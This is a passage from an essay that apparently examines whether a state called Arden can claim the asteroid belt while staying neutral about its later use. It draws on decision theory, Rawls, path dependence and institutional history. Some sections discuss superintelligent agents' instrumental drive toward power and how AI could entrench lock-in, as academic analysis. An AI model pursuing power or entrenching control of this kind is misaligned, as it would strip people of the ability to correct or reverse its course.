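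J. Dmitri Gallow's criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* goes further. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which acts those desires would make rational. In any single choice between two acts, those desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Over a series of choices, however, the agent is biased towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping more choices for later. For example, if it sees five prizes on five successive days and may take only one, it will usually pass up the first, which has only a one in five chance of being its favourite.

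Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. Having more options also has drawbacks, since it takes longer to choose and other people may be resentful.

Thorstad points out that money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but this doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an asteroid could be useful to nearly all of Arden's citizens even if many of them didn't approve of how Arden got it.

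Gallow borrows a distinction from decision theory that explains how such disapproval gets left out. A "small world" description of a choice omits some of what the agent might care about, such as which act led to the result, while a "grand world" description includes it. In a small world, the asteroid ends up as a mine, a city or a reserve. A grand world description also distinguishes a reserve that nobody ever claimed from one that Arden seized and then decided to protect, and a conservationist may value these very differently. Gallow shows that once the description includes the act, some possible desires will make any given act the best one, even leaving the asteroid alone.

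Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Owning a mountain of iron plainly promotes the goal of building a telescope. Whether owning Mars promotes the goal of leaving it alone depends on whether the two are compatible.

### Different values want different kinds of power

The idea that a claim can be neutral between values partly survives these criticisms. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make each of them. If a resource widens that range in every direction, anyone who prefers some outcomes to others is better off with it. Money, energy and computing power come close to doing this. If claiming the asteroids were free and closed off no options, every citizen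 who cared only about outcomes would have reason to support it.

Real choices nearly always close off some options, though, and then people may disagree about which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. Suppose the solar system has ten possible futures. Arden can have either a veto, which rules out one future and leaves the other nine equally likely, or a boost, which makes one future three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25% chance. The table gives each citizen's chance of a future they consider good.

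| What the citizen wants | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the one terrible future | 100% | 92% |
| To reach the one excellent future | 11% | 25% |

An exclusive claim to half the solar system resembles the boost. It lets Arden do something splendid with its own half but gives it no say over what happens in Boral's. A citizen who mainly fears cruelty might prefer a much smaller share and a right to forbid torture everywhere. So the choice of what to claim already suits some of Arden's citizens better than others, even if all of them gain something.

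Tarsney also notes that one person's power doesn't have to limit another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would give way to anyone who expressed a preference, each has complete power over the toppings. Once people want different things and won't defer to one another, one person's power has to partly limit another's. Even if Arden's claim treated all its own citizens equally, it would leave Boral's people less able to advance their values.

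### Primary goods

Philosophers had a similar argument about money and liberty in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where they wouldn't know even their own conception of a good life. They would still need something to want, so Rawls gave them a list of primary goods that a rational person wants whatever else he or she wants, including rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Arden's citizens are in a real but milder version of this position, and the asteroids are their primary good.

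Thomas Nagel replied in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that the list of primary goods isn't neutral. Primary goods serve many private plans, some better than others. They are much less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one with particular economic relations, or one whose members work together to develop the higher human capacities. Nobody can use a personal share of wealth to buy a society in which people don't care about wealth. Nagel thought the theory assumed an individualist idea of the good, in which each person does best by following their own path without interference.

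Adina Schwartz made a related objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). She described a socialist who believes that a good life consists of fulfilling work in a community, and that more than modest wealth would damage such a life. This person has a reason to want less wealth, though wealth is supposedly a good that everyone wants more of.

Rawls gave a partial answer in the book itself, which is that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. He later abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable, and described primary goods as what free and equal citizens need rather than what everyone wants.

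The right to refuse does less for Schwartz's socialist in Arden than it would in an ordinary country. She can give away her salary, but she is still a citizen of a state that owns half the solar system, with the army, secrecy and envious neighbours that come with it. If she wants humanity to live modestly on one planet, a vote on how to use the asteroids gives her a say in a project she wishes nobody had started.

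### People who object to claiming itself

Some people see the claim itself as the wrong they hoped reflection would prevent. How serious their objection is depends on the kind of claim.

The philosopher Ian Stoner thinks humans should leave Mars alone. One of his principles is that invasive investigation of an object of scientific interest is permissible only if it doesn't threaten what is valuable in the object and there is no adequate alternative. Another is that visitors to a wilderness should tread lightly enough that, after a suitable time, nobody could tell they had been there. A right that exists only on paper satisfies both principles, a single small antenna might, and a self-copying mine satisfies neither.

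Deferral doesn't answer Stoner, at least as Gottlieb reads him in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, because the duty has no end date. Archaeologists have studied the pyramids for well over a century, and that doesn't entitle anyone to turn them into hotels. Similarly, ten years of thought about Mars wouldn't justify having dug it up in the first year.

Gottlieb thinks human survival outweighs the duty. He imagines a newly found pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer, which nobody can reach without destroying the pyramid. He thinks most people would destroy it, and that the case for a colony that might save the whole species is even stronger. Stoner had already argued that a colony on Mars would protect people from only a few dangers, and that shelters and seed banks on Earth would be less destructive. Gottlieb accepts that they may simply disagree about how strong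 the duty is. Survival is also a different reason from Arden's, because destroying a pyramid for a cure is much easier to defend than destroying one in case someone later finds a use for the stones.

Other people believe that space belongs to everyone, which is also the principle behind the law of the international seabed. They could accept a trustee that looked after the asteroids for all of humanity, but they would have trouble accepting one that had appointed itself, kept everybody else out and consulted only its own citizens about what to do next.

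A third group expects expansion to create suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Brian Tomasik, 2011, last updated 2019) gives about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets, simulate ecosystems full of dying creatures, or run vast numbers of useful programs that turned out to feel pain. The estimate is Tomasik's personal judgement and does not count happiness.

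The essay also challenges the main reason for deferring. Option value depends on people choosing well once they have learned more, and Tomasik expects them often to choose badly. If someone found an enormous new source of computing power, most people would want to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. In the earlier option-value example, waiting helped because reflection was certain to find the right use. Suppose instead that after ten years of thought Arden's citizens would still choose wrongly half the time, as judged by someone who cares mainly about suffering. That person would gain nothing from the wait and would still face the risks of the claim.

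Finally, some people think it is wrong to take things without consent, whatever good comes of it. A promise to return them doesn't remove the objection. Someone who drives off in a neighbour's car has still taken it, even if they intend to bring it back. Whether this objection applies to an asteroid depends on whether anyone is entitled to it. There may be nobody to ask if nobody owns it, but if everybody does, Arden needs permission from Boral, from smaller countries, and arguably from people who haven't been born. So Arden can't tell whether its claim needs consent without taking a position on who owns space, which is one of the questions it hoped to leave open.

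### How much good is in more

Citizens who have no objection to claiming may still disagree about how much it is worth. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, compares what is at stake under different theories of population ethics. He cites a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ future people, which assumes ten billion people per century and a 1% chance that civilisation lasts for the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable. Under totalism, failing to create those people would be an immense loss. On a strict person-affecting view it would be no loss, because an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. A moderate version gives new lives some weight. Even at a thousandth of the weight of existing lives, 10¹⁵ new lives would count for as much as a trillion existing ones.

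Gottlieb describes his framework as neutral on whether people should colonise space, and its aim is neutral. He allows for other values, but he makes welfare the main measure of how good a future is and counts only conscious beings as having welfare. Microbes on another planet would therefore add nothing to that measure, even if someone valued them highly.

These differences affect how much danger a citizen would accept to make a claim. Suppose again that Arden would get 5% of the solar system (500 of 10,000 units) by waiting and 50% (5,000 units) by claiming. Suppose also that claiming might start a war that destroyed everything, an outcome worth zero.

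| How the citizen values resources | Value of 500 units | Value of 5,000 units | Highest risk of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 500 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Every tenfold increase counts equally | 2.7 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Nothing beyond the first 100 units counts | 100 | 100 | 0% |

If Arden launches at a 40% risk of war, it acts on the values in the top row and against those in the other two. If it stays at home, it acts against the values in the top row. In either case, its government has decided how much having more asteroids is worth, even though it can honestly say that it hasn't decided what they are for.

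### Whether abstaining is any more neutral

Arden's government can reply to all these critics that if it leaves the asteroids alone, Boral will take them, and nobody in Arden will get to decide how they are used. The invented figures below give the chance that each use eventually wins.

| Final use | If there were no race | If Arden abstains and Boral takes the asteroids | If Arden claims and reflects |
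|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Settlement | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| Untouched reserve | 30% | 0% | 15% |

A value-neutral claim would have to reproduce the column for no race, and Arden's claim doesn't, because it halves the chance of a reserve. But abstaining removes that chance altogether, so a conservationist who cares only about the result should support the claim. Abstaining is neutral in aim and perhaps in justification, but in effect it favours whatever Boral wants. Of the three futures in the table, only the one with no race is neutral, and Arden can't bring it about by itself.

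This reply persuades only people who judge acts entirely by their results. Someone who thinks that seizing the asteroids is wrong won't usually change their mind on hearing that Boral would have done it anyway. They may think that Arden and Boral are each responsible for their own actions.

The reply also depends on Boral being about to move and on Arden staying in control of its own expansion. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay includes a calculation about aliens that also applies here. Suppose Arden's use of space would cause half a unit of suffering and Boral's a full unit. If Arden is sure to keep control, its claim reduces expected suffering whenever Boral is more than 50% likely to take the asteroids otherwise. Now suppose there is an even chance that Arden's expansion comes under the control of people or machines no kinder than Boral. The expected suffering from Arden's claim rises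 to 0.75 units, so even if Arden is the kinder power, its claim reduces expected suffering only if Boral is more than 75% likely to take the asteroids otherwise.

This reply also risks being circular, because Boral's government can make it about Arden. If each claims only because it expects the other to, both will have good evidence that abstaining would have been naive, but neither will learn what the other would have done if left in peace.

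### A weaker standard

Strict neutrality of effect therefore looks unattainable, whether Arden claims or abstains. Liberal philosophers reached a similar conclusion about the state, and several settled for a weaker standard. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state's institutions and policies to accommodate rival ideas of the good equally, whether or not those ideas do equally well afterwards. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *a political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012) defends the view that laws may have unequal effects as long as the state can justify them publicly. On this view, a state may promote things that all its citizens reasonably agree are good, though the post warns that there may be few of these.

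For Arden, the weaker standard might be a claim that most of the parties would accept and that Arden can hand back. The parties have to include people outside Arden, or any seizure that was popular at home would meet the standard. Requiring "most" of them is a compromise between unanimity and a bare majority. If everyone had a veto, those who reject all claims could block Arden's, and Boral would take the asteroids. But a bare majority could ignore those people completely. Accommodating them equally would mean giving each group some of what it cares about most, such as leaving Mars and a good part of the asteroid belt untouched, or banning simulations of suffering animals on everything Arden holds.

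Tomasik recommends a bargain of this kind from the other side. He thinks people who want to go to space will probably go, and will end up with most of the power, so people who worry about suffering should offer to stop opposing them in return for stronger safeguards. He would rather have a good chance of preventing some of the suffering than a tiny chance of preventing all of it. A person who thinks that taking without consent is always wrong cannot make such a bargain, and the most Arden can do for that person is to ask more people before it acts.

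Public justification also limits how much Arden may claim. Hardly anyone in Boral will agree that Arden should have the asteroids so that it can decide later how to use them. More of them might agree that no single power should be able to decide that for everyone. That reason supports only a claim large enough to prevent domination, and it supports an equal claim for Boral.

Arden's ability to return the claim matters because the parties may be wrong to accept it. It would partly answer both Stoner's worry and the worry about common ownership, provided that Arden said in advance who could ask for the asteroids, by what date, and in what condition it would return them. The condition is the hardest of these. Arden could easily return a legal title or an asteroid with an antenna on it, but if its machines have turned the asteroid into more machines, it can give back only the machines. Yet Arden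 can't keep pace with Boral unless its machines multiply.

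## How infrastructure and institutions fix later choices

Suppose Arden's machines hold half the asteroid belt for ten years, Boral keeps to the deal, and Arden's citizens then meet to decide how to use the asteroids. By then there will be many mines, depots, agencies and laws that did not exist at the start. The earlier worked example used a single number, *e*, for the chance that these determine the outcome before the citizens decide. In practice, several separate processes can have this effect, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

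### Equipment that is already there

Infrastructure can fix a later choice even without politics or a mistake. Suppose a site has room for either a mine, which costs 30 to build and yields 50, or an observatory, which costs 40 and yields 80. If the site is empty, Arden should build the observatory, which is worth 40 after costs, compared with 20 for the mine. But suppose Arden has already built the mine because it needed metal to defend its claim. The 30 it spent can't be recovered, so keeping the mine is now worth 50, while replacing it with the observatory is still worth only 40. The citizens would be right to keep the mine, even though their values haven't changed.

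If an observatory could reuse the mine's robots and power plant, and this brought the cost of switching below 30, the observatory would again be the better choice.

In *Path Dependence*, a survey of economic research, Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. That limit is less reassuring for Arden, whose machines would repair and copy themselves.

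Even with ordinary equipment, a design choice can last longer than the equipment itself. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. None of that track or rolling stock is still in use, but railways kept the gauge because new wagons had to fit the old track and new track had to fit the old wagons. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Spain uses a different gauge and has not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost.

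### When each user follows the last

The economist Paul David (1985) made this kind of history famous with the typewriter in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. He identified three causes of lock-in: parts that have to fit together, costs that fall as more people use the same system, and investments that are hard to reverse. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the QWERTY keyboard. Then schools began to teach touch typing on it. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which led more typists to learn QWERTY. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, whereas typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. The layout was originally meant to stop the type bars from jamming, but it became the standard in the 1890s, just as better engineering was solving that problem.

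In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) used a mathematical model to show that chance events can commit an economy to an inferior technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse that commitment. In one version of the model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

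| Number of earlier users | Payoff from A if they all chose A | Payoff from B if they all chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A, which offers 10, over B, which offers 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second user, while B still offers 4. Every later user therefore chooses A too, and the 91st gets 19 instead of the 31 that B would have offered if the first 90 had chosen it.

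In the asteroid belt, A might be mining equipment and B a network of telescopes that is of little use until it is large. If each of Arden's agencies buys whatever works best this year, they will fill the belt with mining equipment even though no one decided to use it for mining. To prevent this, someone would have to subsidise the early users of B.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak keyboard, its best-known rival. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they distinguish three ways in which an early choice can persist. It may do no harm, turn out badly in a way that nobody could have foreseen, or turn out badly even though people knew of a better course that was worth its cost. They regard only the last as a real market failure, and find no proven case of it in private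 markets. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and make the money back later.

This is a good reason not to assume that whatever Arden builds first will last forever. But the remedy requires someone who already knows that B is better, and Arden is waiting because nobody knows. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a choice as inefficient if it was sensible when people made it but is too costly to reverse, though Arden is deferring decisions to prevent that outcome. They also say that less is known about path dependence outside markets, where Arden's agencies would operate.

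Puffert's best example of a costly outcome involves rules as well as equipment. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research Puffert cites, larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Mines and other firms owned many of the small ones, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Those rules dated from the nineteenth century, when wagon owners needed protection from the railways. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

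### Politics in the design

Equipment can also determine who has power over whom. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued this in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), proposing that machines and structures be judged partly by the forms of authority they embody. His best-known example is about 200 low bridges over roads on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and black people who depended on them. If so, the bridges continued to keep people out long after Moses lost his job.

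The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The law already banned buses and lorries from these roads, low bridges were common on similar roads elsewhere, and buses could reach the beaches by other routes.

Winner's general point doesn't depend on the bridges, or on anyone's bad intentions. He also cites a tomato-picking machine that University of California researchers developed. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers wanted to pick tomatoes cheaply, and had no plan to put small farmers out of business.

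Arden's engineers could do something similar. Suppose they can power the belt either from one station that beams energy to every machine or from thousands of small reactors. The station is cheaper, so they build it. Ten years later some citizens want to divide the belt among self-governing communities, but whoever runs the station can cut off power to any of them. Arden could have asked people with different hopes for the belt to examine the design before construction started, but that would have taken time, and Boral might not have waited.

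### Agencies that guard what they hold

Arden would also need an organisation to run the machines. It would hire people who like building and guarding things, and promote those who did it well. Suppose half of its recruits would be happy to hand the asteroids over one day and half would rather keep them. If those who would rather keep them are 20% more likely to win each promotion, they will hold about 71% of the senior posts after five promotions. The citizens will consult these same people, as experts, about whether a handover is safe.

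Such an organisation may outlast its original purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. A vaccine it had helped to fund proved effective in 1955, and three years later the charity turned to birth defects, where it has done useful work. But an agency that Arden created to guard against Boral could also find a new task if Boral stopped being a threat, and it would have weapons and most of the relevant information.

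Governments can design an agency to finish its task and close. In August 1989 the United States set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to take over failed savings banks and sell their assets, so its managers succeeded by reducing what the agency held. It dealt with 747 banks and closed on 31 December 1995, a year before the original deadline.

Arden could reward its officials for giving up assets too, but its agency would have a harder job than the Resolution Trust Corporation, whose purpose from the start was to sell. The agency would have to keep everything intact for ten years and then give it up, and people who are good at preserving assets may be bad at disposing of them.

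### Words written in a hurry

In June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic that divided the newly found lands between them, though neither had a map of South America. The line stopped serving as a border long ago, but Brazilians still speak Portuguese.

Early wording lasts because changing a text usually takes more agreement than keeping it. If an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, a clause can survive with the support of little more than a third. Suppose Arden's founding law says that the agency holds the asteroids "for the benefit of the citizens of Arden". Later debate would mostly be about what counts as a benefit to those citizens. Anyone who concluded that the asteroids belong to all of humanity, or that they matter for their own sake, would have to get the law changed.

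The wording can also go out of date while the people who wrote it are still in office. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 2024 Californian bill that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, because passing a new law takes too long. For Arden, that would give the agency more control over the limits of its own job.

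### Ten years that buy twenty

In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that people can turn brief control into lasting control in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on.

If the leaders have a 95% chance of success at each stage, they have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would keep them in power for 10,230 years. If they instead faced a 5% risk of losing power every ten years, they would have almost no chance of lasting that long. To stay in power forever, they would need the risk to keep falling. If it started at 5% and halved at each stage, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

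A ten-year claim could be the first stage of a longer one. Forces that can keep Boral out of the asteroid belt can also keep out Arden's own voters. The government might ask for another five years because the reflection wasn't finished, then for ten because Boral had rearmed, and both reasons might be true. MacAskill points out that power helps people protect whatever they value, so giving it up can look reckless to them if someone worse might take over. A group that at first only made sure it stayed in office might also extend its control later by making particular laws permanent.

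In the past, rulers eventually died, and the next generation wanted something else. MacAskill expects advanced AI to weaken both limits. Digital minds needn't age, medicine might stop ageing in humans, and the makers of new minds could choose what those minds would want. Suppose that during the ten years of reflection, Arden's agency creates ten million digital workers with the right to vote. If it designed them to enjoy mining, it would already have decided the vote on whether to keep mining. Before launching anything, Arden would need rules on who may design new voters.

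MacAskill's argument draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply, which can happen long before anything stops changing. The paper argues that AI could preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals almost perfectly, and could pursue those goals competently for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because each generation of officials reads the rules a little differently. An institution run by AI could avoid this by consulting the stored originals described earlier.

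Arden could use the same fidelity to keep a promise to stay undecided. It could give the asteroids to an AI guardian whose only goals were to prevent any irreversible use until the citizens had finished reflecting, and then to do as they asked. If its training worked, the guardian would have no career to protect, and no minister could talk it into another 20 years. Such a guardian might be the best available defence against the process MacAskill describes.

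It would still need definitions of "irreversible", "citizens" and "finished". For example, it would have to settle whether diverting an asteroid heading for Earth counts as a use, and whether a million copies of one voter count as a million citizens. If nobody could amend the definitions, a few drafters' answers might remain in force for a million years, but if people could amend them, anyone who gained control of the amendment process could redefine "finished". Arden might compromise by making the guardian's term easy to end early and impossible to extend. That would prevent endless extensions, but it would also cut short a reflection that needed more time.

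### Dates, trustees and handovers

An expiry date forces people to reconsider an arrangement, but it doesn't make them end it. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel introduced an income tax for three years, to close a deficit and allow cuts in other taxes. Parliament renewed it. In 1853 William Gladstone announced a plan to abolish it by 1860, but the Crimean War then broke out. The tax still legally expires every 5 April, and Parliament renews it each year because the government could not manage without the money.

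Arden would face the same difficulty if it began to pay for schools and pensions with income from the belt's metal. It could put that income into a fund that nobody may spend until the final decision, but it would then have to pay for the claim out of other taxes. The rule for what happens if nobody agrees on an extension also matters, as it does for temporary bans on claims.

Another safeguard is to give the resources to a trustee who is not allowed to profit from them, though much depends on the details. In 1949 the United Nations decided that Italy should run its former colony of Somalia for ten years and then leave. Representatives of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines were stationed in Mogadishu to advise and monitor the Italians. Somalis elected a legislature in 1956, and a Somali government took over most domestic affairs. The country became independent on 1 July 1960, five months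 before the deadline.

In 1920 the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, in trust for its inhabitants. The mandate had no end date. In 1949 South Africa gave the territory's white residents six seats in its own parliament, and the governing party won all six the next year. The United Nations ended the mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal, but South Africa stayed until 1990.

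The deadline and the observers probably helped in Somalia, but Italy was also a defeated power that was losing money there. South Africa had a strong presence in its territory, had settlers and mines to protect there, and drew political support from it. Arden would be much more like South Africa. A trustee with no stake in the asteroids would be safer, but it would need enough force to keep Boral away, and Arden would have to trust the trustee not to use that force against Arden.

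Arden could reduce this danger by separating the people who hold the asteroids from the people who decide what to do with them. The US constitution similarly gives the president command of the army but leaves its funding to Congress, which may not fund it for more than two years at a time. This has helped to keep the army under civilian control, though the army has remained permanent. The two groups also have to be independent of each other. If each has a 20% chance of being controlled by people who want to keep the asteroids, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are is only 4%. If one leader appoints both groups, that chance rises back towards 20%.

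General-purpose equipment deals with the problems raised by the mine and the observatory, but machines that can do many jobs usually do each of them less well. Even a 10% longer doubling time would leave Arden far behind within a few years. General-purpose machines are also easier to turn into weapons, so Boral may find them more alarming than a mine.

Leaving some asteroids alone would protect options that no equipment can restore. Because growth is exponential, the last doubling uses half of all the material. If Arden stopped three doublings early, seven eighths of its asteroids would remain untouched. With machines that double every month, that is only three months before the material runs out, but Arden would end up with an eighth of the machines it could have had. It could safely accept this only if Boral stopped too or if defence required very few resources.

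A handover is more likely to work if people have practised it. A 1903 treaty was meant to give the United States permanent control of the Panama Canal and the land around it. In 1977 the two countries agreed that Panama would take over the canal at the end of 1999. During the transition, an American ran the canal with a Panamanian deputy until 1990, when a Panamanian took the top job and an American became deputy. Panamanians gradually took over most of the other jobs, and the transfer took place on schedule on 31 December 1999. Even so, President Trump declared in January 2025 that the United States would take the canal back.

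The rehearsal settled who would run the canal, but it couldn't reopen the question of whether there should be one. The builders had flooded a valley of more than 400 square kilometres, and much of the country's economy had grown up around the ships. Arden's citizens could likewise receive the asteroid belt on the promised day, from officials who had rehearsed every step, and find that what had already been built there had largely decided how it would be used.

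### Building the power to govern first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments acquire the capacity to regulate AI now and decide later how to use it. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Companies would report on their most advanced models, the law would protect whistleblowers, and governments would test models, improve security at AI companies and hire more experts. Winter and Bullock think this preparation will take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They would spend almost unlimited money on it because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost.

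They recognize the problem of lock-in, and argue against regulating early partly because regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect. They also consider the objection that a government with regulatory powers will start to find unnecessary uses for them, and reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators. They deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to entrench itself. They would also like to forbid officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

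Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter version of the argument that nobody can promise that governments won't abuse the new powers. A reader replied that the US Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, at will. Control of an agency can therefore change after the agency is created.

The proposal avoids much of the trouble that Arden faces. A government that collects reports and hires experts doesn't stop others from doing the same, and hiring an expert is far easier to reverse than dismantling an asteroid. Its capacity also doesn't double every month. But the agency would still attract people who believe in its work, and would get better at dealing with whichever dangers its tests could measure. The early wording matters too. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's AI Act regulates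 models rather than the companies that make them, and that this has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

The larger difficulty is that while the government prepares, AI companies would go on building data centres, winning customers and gaining political influence, which would make them harder to stop later. Winter and Bullock might not mind, because they think a ban on advanced AI would be bad policy and expect new technology to do more good than harm in the long run. But it would be a problem for someone who wants to keep the option of a ban, because a ban would become harder to impose every year even though the government had never decided against it.
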